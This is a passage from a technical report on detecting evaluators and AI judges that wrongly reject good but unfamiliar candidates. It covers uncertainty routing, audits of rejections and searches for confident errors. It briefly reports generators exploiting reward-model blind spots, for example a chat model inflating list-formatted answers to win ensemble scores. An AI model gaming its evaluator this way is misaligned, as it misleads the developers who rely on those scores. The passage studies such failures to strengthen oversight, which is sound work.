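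Even these more varied ensembles had shared faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against one, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%, and the ensemble's members all favored the change. They explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. In all their examples, the ensemble wrongly accepts answers. Its members could just as easily agree on scores that are too low and wrongly reject answers, though the study did not test that case. More recently, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes ensembles as more robust under distribution shift but still having exploitable blind spots.

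Some evidence suggests that ensemble members trained on the same data disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen language model and differed only in their separately trained output layers. On four sets of test responses, the variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4. That average corresponds to a substantial standard deviation of about 2 points.

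Some of this variance may be meaningless, however, because one member might score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another while ranking them identically. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. Developers can also measure how much members disagree about the difference between two responses' scores, since subtracting the scores cancels any constant offset.

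### Distance from the training data

Developers can also use the Mahalanobis distance, described earlier for testing an evaluator, to choose which candidates go to the stronger judge while the evaluator is in use. They compute the distance for familiar candidates kept out of training and set a threshold at, say, the 95th percentile. The system sends any candidate beyond that threshold to the stronger judge. Because the distance doesn't depend on the evaluator's verdict, a candidate can be sent even if every evaluator confidently rejects it.

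In the worked example, this threshold would send the judge about 45 of the 900 familiar candidates. If it also sent 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, the judge would receive about 135 candidates, including about 17 of the 19 good unfamiliar ones that the evaluator had rejected. The score band would have sent none of those 17.

The mean of the training data is a poor reference point if the data form several clusters, because a candidate between two clusters can lie close to the mean without resembling any example. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest training example avoids this problem, but the system must then store and search the training features.

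Both measures depend on the features, and a network's features can place a new kind of input among the old ones, as Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats. Distance also can't show whether an unfamiliar candidate is worth sending to the judge. If a generator produces a lot of garbage, most of the distant candidates will be garbage, so the judge will mostly evaluate garbage.

Neither distance nor disagreement helps much when the evaluator has learned from its training set that "different" means "bad". In the earlier example with two bell curves, the good candidate at distance 4 had many negative examples near it, so no measure of missing data would flag it. Developers can measure distance from the good examples alone, but then ordinary bad candidates will look distant too.

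### A Gaussian-process output layer

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used an existing method called SNGP to replace the final layer of a reward model with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This lets a single model produce both a score and an uncertainty in one pass.

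1. The network turns its input into a vector of features h. A limit on the weights in one of its layers, called spectral normalization, helps keep distances between feature vectors in line with distances between inputs.
2. A fixed random transformation turns h into D new features, φ = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b). The developers draw W and b at random and never train them.
3. The unadjusted logit is g = φ · β, where β is a list of learned weights.
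4. After training, one more pass over the data adds up how much evidence there is in each direction: C⁻¹ = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ. The sum runs over the training examples, pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i, I is the identity matrix, and τ is a small constant.
5. For a new input, the uncertainty factor is u = √(1 + λφᵀCφ), where λ sets its strength. The reported logit is g/u.

If many training examples have features in the same direction as the new input, φᵀCφ is small and u stays close to 1. If few do, u grows and pulls the score toward 0.5.

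That pull is usually too weak to bring a rejected candidate's score into the band from 0.2 to 0.8. For example, a logit of −3.9, the fallback for a base rate of 2%, divided by an uncertainty factor of 1.45 gives an adjusted logit of −2.7 and a score of about 0.06, which is still a rejection. The factor would have to reach 2.8 to raise the score to 0.2, and in one of Xu and colleagues' tests, only 2.0% of inputs had a factor above even 1.45. The factor itself must therefore trigger the routing, whatever the adjusted score, which is how Xu and colleagues use it.

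Under the paper's settings (τ = 0.001 and λ = 10), the formula gives a factor of about 100 to an input whose features have nothing in common with any training example. None of the test inputs reached 10, so the network evidently gave all of them features that overlapped with those of its training examples. Like distance, then, the output layer can only respond to unfamiliarity that the features preserve.

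### A test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge

Xu and colleagues built their evaluator from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained it on 6,766 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons, and presented each pair in both orders so that position would not affect its judgments. The stronger judge was DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it picks the better response or declares a tie.

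The evaluator scores pairs because the overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Even unlimited data would not settle it, so it is unclear what uncertainty about a single response's score would mean. The difference between two responses does not have this problem. (A verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions doesn't have it either, so developers could presumably fit the same layer to one that scores single candidates.)

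Xu and colleagues route on epistemic uncertainty alone, measured by u. They argue that a stronger judge may add little when a pair's predicted probability is near 0.5 because people disagree about it. When the uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, a judge that generalizes better may get the pair right. The score band would do the opposite, sending the pairs people disagree about and accepting confident verdicts on pairs that the training data covers poorly.

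Xu and colleagues' harder test, RM-Bench, has 11,943 pairs of responses written so that style often points to the wrong answer. For comparison, they also sent the same number of random pairs to the stronger judge.

| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, sent by uncertainty | Accuracy, sent at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
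| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to the stronger judge achieved 69% of the improvement from sending all of them, compared with 45% when pairs were chosen at random. When only 2.0% were sent, the advantage over random choice was 0.2 points. On this test, uncertainty was therefore useful for dividing the pairs roughly in half, but the highest uncertainty values did not identify a small group that badly needed the stronger judge.

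Results were similar on RewardBench, an easier set of 2,985 pairs. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the stronger judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when pairs were chosen at random. On this set, choosing by uncertainty already beat random choice by 0.8 points when 1.9% of pairs were sent, though that was only 58 pairs.

The judge also took longer on pairs sent to it because the evaluator was uncertain. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for the same number chosen at random and 5,642 for all pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the uncertain pairs were harder. Most of the improvement came in math and code, where the evaluator started out weakest. The test therefore can't separate unfamiliar pairs from difficult ones, and it did not include a separate result for good but unusual responses.

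Xu and colleagues then trained a generator on the routed scores. When 18.3% of pairs were sent to the judge based on uncertainty, the generator won 29.8% of comparisons against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It won 28.1% when trained without the judge and 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were sent to the judge at random. The margins of error were about two points, so these differences could be due to chance.

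### Asking the judge more than once

A language-model judge that samples its answers can give a different verdict each time. If it judges a candidate k times, the share of later verdicts that match the first is

agreement = (number of later verdicts that match) / (k − 1)

and the system sends the candidate to a stronger judge when agreement is low. For numerical grades, the standard deviation does the same job.

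In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness across 36 combinations of language model and dataset. The models were answering questions, not judging candidates. With 100 further samples per question, a right answer had higher agreement than a wrong one 83.6% of the time on average (the AUROC, where 50% is chance). When the models instead stated their confidence in words or numbers, the average was 63.5%.

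A hundred samples may cost more than one call to a better judge. Zollo and colleagues therefore also trained a small predictor on whether pairs of answers agreed, which needs only one answer at run time. The predictor reached an AUROC of about 0.69, or 0.71 with five samples per training question.

Repeated sampling measures whether a judge is consistent, but a judge can be consistently wrong, which Zollo and colleagues list as a limitation. If a judge rejects a strange but correct proof 98% of the time, five verdicts will all be rejections about 90% of the time, and the system will treat this as certainty. The method also doesn't apply to an ordinary scalar evaluator, which returns the same score on every run. Developers can add randomness by switching off some of the network's units on each run (Monte Carlo dropout), but Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this may fail far from the data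 in the same way as an ensemble.

### When the signal barely beats random choice

Landesberg's study of GPT-5 choosing among four responses to each prompt also tested routing. For a quarter of 500 prompts, the system could look up the reference scores and take the best response. These lookups were never wrong, so routing to a real judge would have helped less.

The simplest signal was the margin between the two highest scores. Another was the width of the 95% confidence interval that GPT-5 was prompted to give with each score.

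| How the system chose which prompts to look up | Average quality | Share of the possible gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Perfect knowledge of the gain | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin could hardly have done better, because the top scores were tied on 99% of the prompts. Landesberg also identifies a deeper problem, which is that an uncertain verdict is not always a costly one. For any signal,

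expected gain = chance that the verdict is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

Across all 5,000 prompts, larger margins came with slightly fewer errors, but those errors tended to be slightly more serious. The two effects roughly canceled, so the margin was almost unrelated to the gain.

A low average score across a prompt's four responses was a better reason to consult the reference than a tie between the top responses. Among prompts with such a tie, consulting the reference gained 0.124 when the average score was below 0.7, but only 0.052 when it was above 0.9. This fits the concern about wrongful rejection, although some of the low-scoring prompts may simply have had more room for improvement.

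Landesberg derives a limit on what any router can add. If it sends a share b of the prompts, its improvement over random choice is at most

σ √(b(1 − b))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gain that the signal predicts. The margin and the average score together explained only about 3% of the variance in the gain, so σ was about 17% of the gain's own standard deviation. With b at a quarter, a router using these two signals could then beat random choice by at most 7.5% of that standard deviation.

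The stated 95% intervals were badly calibrated, containing the reference score only 74% of the time. They still helped, because routing uses only their order. Their correlation with the gain was 0.26, and on 150 held-out prompts they again captured about a quarter of the possible gain. On a set of math problems, however, the correlation was only 0.13.

Scoring each response five times gave a signal as strong as the intervals but took 20 calls per prompt instead of four. It also made GPT-5's own choices slightly more accurate. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close took 7.7 calls and kept 87% of the improvement in accuracy.

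Landesberg recommends random allocation as a strong baseline when the stakes are low. It is especially useful when an evaluator confidently rejects unfamiliar candidates, because it gives every rejected candidate some chance of reaching the judge. A router that relies entirely on a poor signal may never send some of them.

### Routing an agent's steps

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that carry out tasks step by step and hand difficult steps to a larger model. Its results show that relying on a single signal can fail badly and that combining signals can recover much of the loss. One of the paper's routers used only entropy, a measure of how evenly the small model spreads its probability over possible next words. Like a score band, this router sends a step to the larger model when the small model's own probabilities show uncertainty.

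On household tasks in a text-based world, the entropy router sent 0.0% of steps to the larger model, even though 35.4% of the small model's runs failed. The small model evidently chose wrong actions with little spread in its probabilities. Hemadri and colleagues then trained a router on 15 measurements, including entropy, verifier scores for several possible actions, and task progress. This router sent 41.7% of steps to the larger model and raised the success rate from 64.6% to 98.2%.

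The verifiers' AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones was 0.856 on programming tasks and about 0.78 on the household tasks, but only 0.508 on computer terminal tasks, barely better than chance. On the terminal tasks, the average verifier score was 0.406 for steps in successful runs and 0.398 for steps in failed ones. This verifier was a set of hand-written rules that looked for signs such as error messages, so its result isn't evidence about learned evaluators. But it does show that scores can be reasonable for single steps and still be almost useless for predicting the outcome when averaged over a run.

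The combined router still raised the success rate on the terminal tasks from 81.1% to 93.3% while sending 33.9% of steps. A router built from fixed rules reached 95.0% but sent 66.0%. For one of the small models, removing the verifier measurements lowered the success rate from 95.7% to 90.6%, so they seem to have helped despite the poor AUROC. But Hemadri and colleagues removed them without retraining the router, which could have caused part of the drop.

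This approach needs examples of failure for training. Hemadri and colleagues could see which runs had failed, and they labeled every step in those runs as risky. To train a similar router for a proof evaluator, developers would need to know which of the evaluator's rejections were wrong, which they can learn only by having someone check a sample of the rejected proofs.

### A stronger judge with the same blind spot

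Routing helps only if the judge accepts good candidates that the evaluator rejected. Suppose a perfect signal sends the judge all 99 unfamiliar rejected candidates in the worked example, 19 of which are good. If the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, the system recovers 17 good candidates and accepts four bad ones. If the judge accepts only 5% of the good ones, as the evaluator did, the system recovers one. The other 18 now have two rejections each, and readers of the record will probably take the second as confirmation of the first.

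A judge's overall recall doesn't show which of these will happen. If r is the evaluator's recall on unfamiliar candidates and q is the judge's recall on the good ones that the evaluator rejects, then sending every rejected candidate gives a combined recall of

r + (1 − r)q

Suppose the evaluator and the judge each have a recall of 60% when tested separately. If their errors are independent, q, the share of good candidates rejected by the evaluator that the judge accepts, is also 60%, and the combined recall is 84%. If they reject the same good candidates, q is zero and the combined recall stays at 60%, however many calls the system makes. So developers should test the judge on good unfamiliar candidates that the evaluator has already rejected.

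A larger judge can share a smaller one's errors if both learned from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to check generators trained against smaller ones. It was more accurate on familiar summaries (79.5%, compared with 71.4% for the next size down), but it had learned from the same human preferences. They repeated the check with PaLM-2, a Google language model that they prompted to compare responses without training it on those preferences. The PaLM-2 comparisons showed more cases in which further training had made the generator worse. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate quality. The shared error was wrongful acceptance, and none of the studies described here directly measured shared wrongful rejection of novel work.

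Evaluators from different developers may also share faults. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, used the reward model HPSv2 to choose training examples. The resulting image models scored well on other public reward models. GPT-4's ratings were also good for one of the two base models, but mostly favored a competitor for the other. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that HPSv2 and many other reward models share biases.

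A judge of equal accuracy can be worth consulting if it errs on different candidates. On the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, Xu and colleagues' small evaluator was right 95.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%, but sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 98.3%. The two must have made different mistakes, and the uncertainty factor must have picked out many of the pairs that the small evaluator got wrong and the judge got right.

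For novel work, a general language model may be a poor second judge even when its training data are different. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers that solve a problem themselves rejected about half of the right answers to the hardest problems. A judge that prefers predictable text would also tend to mark down the same unusual candidates as the first judge. It is safer to use a judge that works differently, such as one that runs the program, checks the proof formally, builds the design or asks an expert who has been told to accept unfamiliar methods. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people, whose answers could become new training data.

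## Finding wrongful rejections in a running system

Nobody normally tests rejected candidates, so a running system's log shows their low scores but not whether any were good. Developers can check the accepted candidates to measure precision, the share of them that are good, but precision doesn't count the good candidates that the evaluator rejected. In the worked example at the start, the evaluator accepted one unfamiliar candidate, which was good, so its precision on unfamiliar candidates was 100% even though it rejected 19 of the 20 good ones. A test set built before deployment can expose this fault, but only for the kinds of candidate that the developers thought to include.

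### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes an older version of the problem in medicine. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, which distorts estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy. Statisticians have studied this "verification bias" since at least 1983.

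*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. A model then rejects the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge did. Developers could do the same with evaluators of different strictness, but they would still learn nothing about candidates that every evaluator rejects.

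*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail too, even if the model has all the information that the decision-makers had. One common correction gives more weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones, but if an evaluator rejects every proof of some kind, there are no labeled proofs of that kind to weight. The paper suggests filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. That may be reasonable when the experts are reliable, but an evaluator's consistent rejections may be the errors that developers are looking for.

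### How lenders learn about rejected applicants

Banks have faced this problem for decades because they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Guessing the missing outcomes is called reject inference, and *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed methods for doing it. Some methods fit a model to accepted applicants and extrapolate it to rejected ones. These methods need assumptions about how the two groups are related, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites tests from 2004 in which one such assumption held only under narrow conditions.

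*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. It concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct for. It also cites a 2026 finding that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model using reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall collapses.

A lender can approve some applicants it would normally reject and see who repays, instead of guessing who would have. Ditrich calls this enlargement in *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and did something similar by approving 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of the applicants it had accepted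 in the usual way.

Selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if every rejected applicant in the data had defaulted, the combined bad rate for accepted and rejected applicants would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from another period. An audit of an evaluator should therefore draw its random sample from the same batch as the rejections it is meant to represent.

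Kozodoi and colleagues also measured how misleading tests on accepted cases can be. In a simulation, when they tested a model on past accepted applicants, 1.4% of the loans it would approve went bad. On new applicants, 21% did. Their form of reject inference recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the biased training data, and they describe its potential as modest.

A method for evaluating a model was more successful. It randomly assigns each rejected applicant an outcome, using an assumed probability, and averages the results over many draws. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimating the model's AUROC from 0.123 to 0.011. The assumed probabilities can come from the current model's scores. *Fighting Sampling Bias* found that this works better than ignoring rejected applicants.

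The same method would hide the fault in an evaluator that confidently rejects unfamiliar work. In the worked example, all 974 rejected candidates scored 0.02, so the method would give an estimate of about 19 good ones among them, close to the true 22. But it would assign only 2 of these to the 99 unfamiliar rejections, which contain 19 good candidates, and the other 17 or 18 to the 875 familiar rejections, which contain 3.

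Evaluating a rejected proof is usually easier than following up a rejected borrower, because the proof is still on disk and someone can check it at any time. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* uses a similar advantage in automated trading. Its system keeps recording the market after it rejects a trade, so it can measure the outcomes of rejected trades directly.

### A random audit of rejections

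The most dependable way to find wrongful rejections is to check a random sample of them:

1. Keep every rejected candidate, along with its score, the evaluator's version and a measure of unfamiliarity that doesn't use the score.
2. Sort the rejections into groups by unfamiliarity, and give each group a fixed probability of audit that is greater than zero.
3. Draw candidates at random with those probabilities. Have an expert or an exact check evaluate each one fully, without seeing the score.
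4. Weight each result by the inverse of its probability of audit.
5. Decide before looking at the results how many good candidates would trigger an investigation.

Developers should log accepted and rejected candidates in the same format. Otherwise, some differences between the groups can come only from record-keeping, as *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows with LendingClub data from 2012, when the company issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. The recorded amount for a rejected application is the amount requested, but for an issued loan, the credit department may have reduced it.

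The weighting in step 4 gives this estimate:

estimated number of good rejections = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the audited candidates, yᵢ is 1 if candidate i is good and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the probability that developers audit it. If they audit one candidate in ten, each good one they find counts as ten. Without this weighting, a group they audit heavily would count for too much.

#### The audit on the invented example

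Suppose the developers have enough money to check 100 of the 974 rejections. They could draw them uniformly from all the rejections, or take 50 from the 99 unfamiliar ones and 50 from the 875 familiar ones. The table gives the average result of each plan.

| Sample | Good ones found | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of all 974 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| 50 of the 99 unfamiliar | 9.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
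| 50 of the 875 familiar | 0.2 | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| The two samples of 50 together | 9.8 | | 8.0 |

Both plans give the correct total of 22 on average, but the uniform sample has a standard error of 13.7, which makes its estimate for a single batch almost useless. The uniform sample also has about a 9% chance of finding no good candidates. The split sample finds four times as many good candidates and shows which group they belong to.

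A typical split sample might contain 10 good unfamiliar candidates and no good familiar ones, giving an estimated total of 10 × 1.98, or about 20. For the unfamiliar group alone, the 95% interval is about 12 to 28. Since the evaluator accepted only one good unfamiliar candidate, its recall on that group is between about 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to act on.

The audit is much less informative about familiar rejections. A sample of 50 has an 84% chance of containing no good candidates, but that result would also be plausible if as many as about 50 of the 875 were good. If the sample contained one of the three good candidates, the estimated total would jump to 37. Averaging over ten similar batches would reduce the standard error for the split sample from 8.0 to 2.5 per batch.

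Spending all 100 checks on unfamiliar rejections would find all 19 good ones in that group, but the developers would then have to assume that the other 875 rejections were correct. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes the danger of such an assumption in a study that accepted some labels from AI readers of administrative texts and estimated the rest from human review. The resulting interval left out any error in the accepted labels. In 3 of 30 trials at one setting, the system accepted every label, so the interval had no width and could be right only if the total error was exactly zero.

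A similar plan can work for content moderation, where almost all posts are harmless and reviewers want to know how many harmful ones a platform missed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found in simulations that using a trained classifier to sample posts by group estimates recall efficiently. For an evaluator that confidently rejects unfamiliar candidates, the groups must be based on a measure of unfamiliarity, because the rejected candidates may all have the same score.

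#### Missing verdicts and alarm levels

Experts may fail to reach a verdict on some audited candidates. According to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), dividing by the number of completed reviews can bias an estimate if the chance of completing a review depends on the candidate's score. That chance could also depend on how strange the candidate is. Suppose experts find 7 good candidates among 40 unfamiliar ones and give up on the 10 strangest. Counting those 10 as bad gives an estimate of 14 good candidates in the group, and counting them as good gives 34. Reporting both estimates is more honest than dropping the 10 without saying so.

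Developers can use the scores to set an alarm level. A score of 0.02 implies that about one in 50 rejected candidates is good, so developers might agree to investigate any group in which 50 checks find at least four good candidates. If the true share is 2%, a group will trigger the alarm less than 2% of the time, and if it is 19%, about 99% of the time. But false alarms become more common as the number of groups grows. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round is 30%, which falls to 6% if the alarm level is five.

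The audit rate can change over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) showed that, in a simple setting, the best acceptance threshold starts lenient and becomes stricter as labels accumulate. By the same logic, developers should probably audit more after they replace the generator or evaluator, then less as evidence builds up.

Some lending methods for limiting the cost of exploration would be a mistake here. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes a method that limits both how often a lender approves applicants who score below its threshold and how far below the threshold they can score. A minimum score makes sense if low scores are roughly right and every bad loan loses money. For an evaluator, it would exclude the candidates with scores near zero, which are the ones that may have been wrongly rejected, and checking a candidate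 that turns out to be bad takes only the reviewer's time.

### Why checking the least certain cases fails

Developers often choose candidates for labeling by uncertainty sampling, which picks those with scores closest to 0.5. This helps refine the boundary between good and bad candidates, but like routing by score band, it misses confident rejections because their scores are far from 0.5.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), distinguish known unknowns, where a model's confidence is low, from unknown unknowns, where its confidence is high but its answer is wrong. They note that most strategies for choosing cases to label select known unknowns. Uniform sampling can find both, but slowly when errors are rare. In their example, a classifier detects hate speech on web pages, and fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind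 of page, reviewers have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless.

When a hate classifier gives a score near zero to one of the few pages that should get a high one, the error is much like a wrongful rejection.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to look for web pages that a classifier misjudged. A worker submitted a web address, saw the classifier's verdict at once, and could claim that it was wrong. Trusted reviewers then checked the claim. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error they found, with larger bonuses for errors the classifier had made more confidently.

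An earlier version of Attenberg and colleagues' task paid workers the same bonus for any error they found in the classifier. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since these were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and claimed the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers therefore set one task for finding harmless pages that were flagged and another for finding harmful pages that were missed. Someone paying experts to test an evaluator could likewise ask only for good candidates that it rejects.

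For hate speech, the classifier had misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The comparison favors the workers, who could see the classification and look at any number of pages before submitting one. More strikingly, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors the workers found, whereas most errors in the random sample were near misses.

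A model trained on some of the workers' finds could classify others fairly well, so the finds had something in common. But that model did poorly on errors from the random sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the workers' finds, so neither method could have replaced the other.

Later projects searched in other ways. Google ran a public contest, announced in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, to find images that models confidently misclassify. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns simple rules approximating the model's confident predictions, then challenges people to find exceptions. For a proof evaluator, a rule might be "rejects proofs under ten lines", and a mathematician could look for correct proofs that short.

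Searches of this kind can find examples of a fault, but they can't show how common it is, because the examples aren't a random sample of the rejections.

### Searching groups of rejections with a bandit algorithm

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that automatically chooses which cases to check. It assumes that confident errors cluster in certain kinds of cases. In one example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats learns to rely on color, so it confidently labels white dogs as cats. Developers could apply the method to an evaluator by searching among the candidates it confidently scored as bad.

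1. Collect every case that the model assigned to the chosen class with confidence above a threshold, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set at 0.65.
2. Divide these into groups with short descriptions, such as the presence of one word and the absence of another. A greedy procedure favors descriptions that cover many remaining cases and keep cases with similar features and scores together.
3. Check one random case from each group.
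4. For each group i, compute ū(i) + b(i). Here ū(i) is the average reward from the group so far, and b(i) = √(2 log N / Nᵢ), where N is the number of checks in all groups and Nᵢ the number in this one.
5. Check a random case from the group with the highest total, update the figures and repeat until the budget runs out.

Finding an error earns a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for checking. The term b(i) is large for groups with few checks, so the search returns to them in case their early results were unlucky. Choosing between options like this is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Because checked cases leave the group, Lakkaraju and colleagues give older results less weight as the group shrinks.

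In the worked example, this rule would assign about 70 of 100 checks to the unfamiliar rejections and about 30 to the familiar ones, if we ignore the adjustments for cost and for groups that run out of candidates. It would find about 13 good candidates, compared with 10 for the even split.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on movie snippets, product reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs, after leaving some kinds of example out of the training data. On the pictures, it did better than random checks and uncertainty sampling. It also did better than methods that checked the pictures furthest from the training data, even though those methods had access to that data and it didn't. The bandit learns from each check which unfamiliar cases the model gets wrong, which distance alone doesn't show. It soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from training,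 and checked fewer white cats.

#### Criticism of what the search rewards

The method rewards every error equally, which has drawn two objections. Bansal and Weld argued in 2018 that this encourages collecting near-copies of one error, and proposed rewarding errors that are spread out. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, pointed out that some confident predictions should be wrong. A model that is 70% confident should err 30% of the time, so finding those errors doesn't reveal a fault.

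Maurer and Bennette instead divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidence scores predict:

standardized discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

A ratio of 1 means the model is wrong about as often as its scores imply. In the worked example, a rejection scored 0.02 has a confidence of 0.98, so 50 checks should find one error. The unfamiliar sample has 9.6 errors, for a ratio of 9.6, while the uniform sample of 100 has a ratio of 1.1. Detecting the fault would therefore require calculating the ratio for each group rather than for all rejections together.

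Bennette, Maurer and Sisti used this ratio in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) to compare the bandit, Bansal and Weld's method, uncertainty sampling and random checks. They ran each method 1,000 times on three image datasets, with 50 checks per run. On two datasets, all four methods had ratios near 1, so they found little more than the expected number of errors. On the third, the ratio was nearly 2 for all four, including random checks. The methods also spread their checks about equally widely, which suggests that Bansal and Weld's worry about near-copies mattered little there.

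Bennette and colleagues' own method looks for images whose predicted label changes after a smaller alteration than the model's confidence would suggest. On images of cats and dogs, it found four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 checks and more than twice as many in the first 50. The method relies on tiny changes to pixels, so it has no direct equivalent for proofs or programs. It might also miss an evaluator's worst errors, since a score can be both badly wrong and hard to change.

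These results are a reason to run a plain random audit first. Developers can then use a bandit to look for more wrongful rejections in the groups where the audit found them. They should keep the bandit's results out of the weighted estimate, because it doesn't draw candidates with fixed probabilities.

### Language-model judges

The studies of these searches tested classifiers of images and short texts, not language models acting as judges. More recent work on judges mostly compares their scores with people's. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, compared each judge with human reviewers and classified it as harsh, lenient, equivalent or, if the result was unclear, inconclusive. It used margins set in advance, one of which was 0.20 points in the expected score. A judge needed a 95% probability of falling within the margin to count as equivalent.

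Setting margins in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but an average can hide harsh scoring of a small group of answers. If a judge scored 5% of answers two points too low because they were unfamiliar and scored the rest fairly, its average would be only 0.1 points too low, well within the margin. The same test on only the unfamiliar answers would classify the judge as harsh.

When a judge writes out its reasons, developers could also group its rejections by the stated objection, such as "nonstandard notation" or "skips a step", and check a sample from each group. This can help even if the stated reason isn't the real cause of the score, as long as error rates differ between the groups.

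### Signs that need no labels

Checking candidates takes time, so developers can also watch for changes that suggest where to look. None of these changes proves that a rejection was wrong.

| Sign | How wrongful rejection could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted candidates become less varied | The evaluator accepts only familiar kinds | The generator has become less varied, or users are asking for a narrower range of things |
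| More scores fall at the floor or the base rate | More candidates are unlike the training data | The generator has become worse, the problems are harder, or a bug is cutting candidates short |
| Unfamiliar candidates are accepted less often | The evaluator can't recognize the good ones | Fewer of them are good |
| Some problems never have an accepted candidate | The only working method is unfamiliar | The generator can't solve them |
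| Harmless rewrites change verdicts | The evaluator depends on familiar form | The rewrites changed the meaning |

A second measurement can often narrow down the cause. If accepted candidates are becoming less varied but the generator's full output is not, the evaluator is more likely to be the cause than the generator. Rescoring a fixed set of old candidates shows whether the evaluator has changed, which is useful when a company hosts the evaluator and may update it without notice. If those scores stay the same while more new candidates score near zero, the candidates or the problems have changed.

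Even a severe fault may barely show in acceptance rates. In the worked example, the evaluator accepted 25 of 900 familiar candidates (2.8%) and 1 of 100 unfamiliar ones. If it accepted both kinds at the same rate, it would still accept at most 1 of the 100 unfamiliar candidates about one time in four. Yet a fifth of the unfamiliar candidates were good, so checking 50 randomly chosen rejections from that group would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

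## Repairing the evaluator without letting bad candidates through

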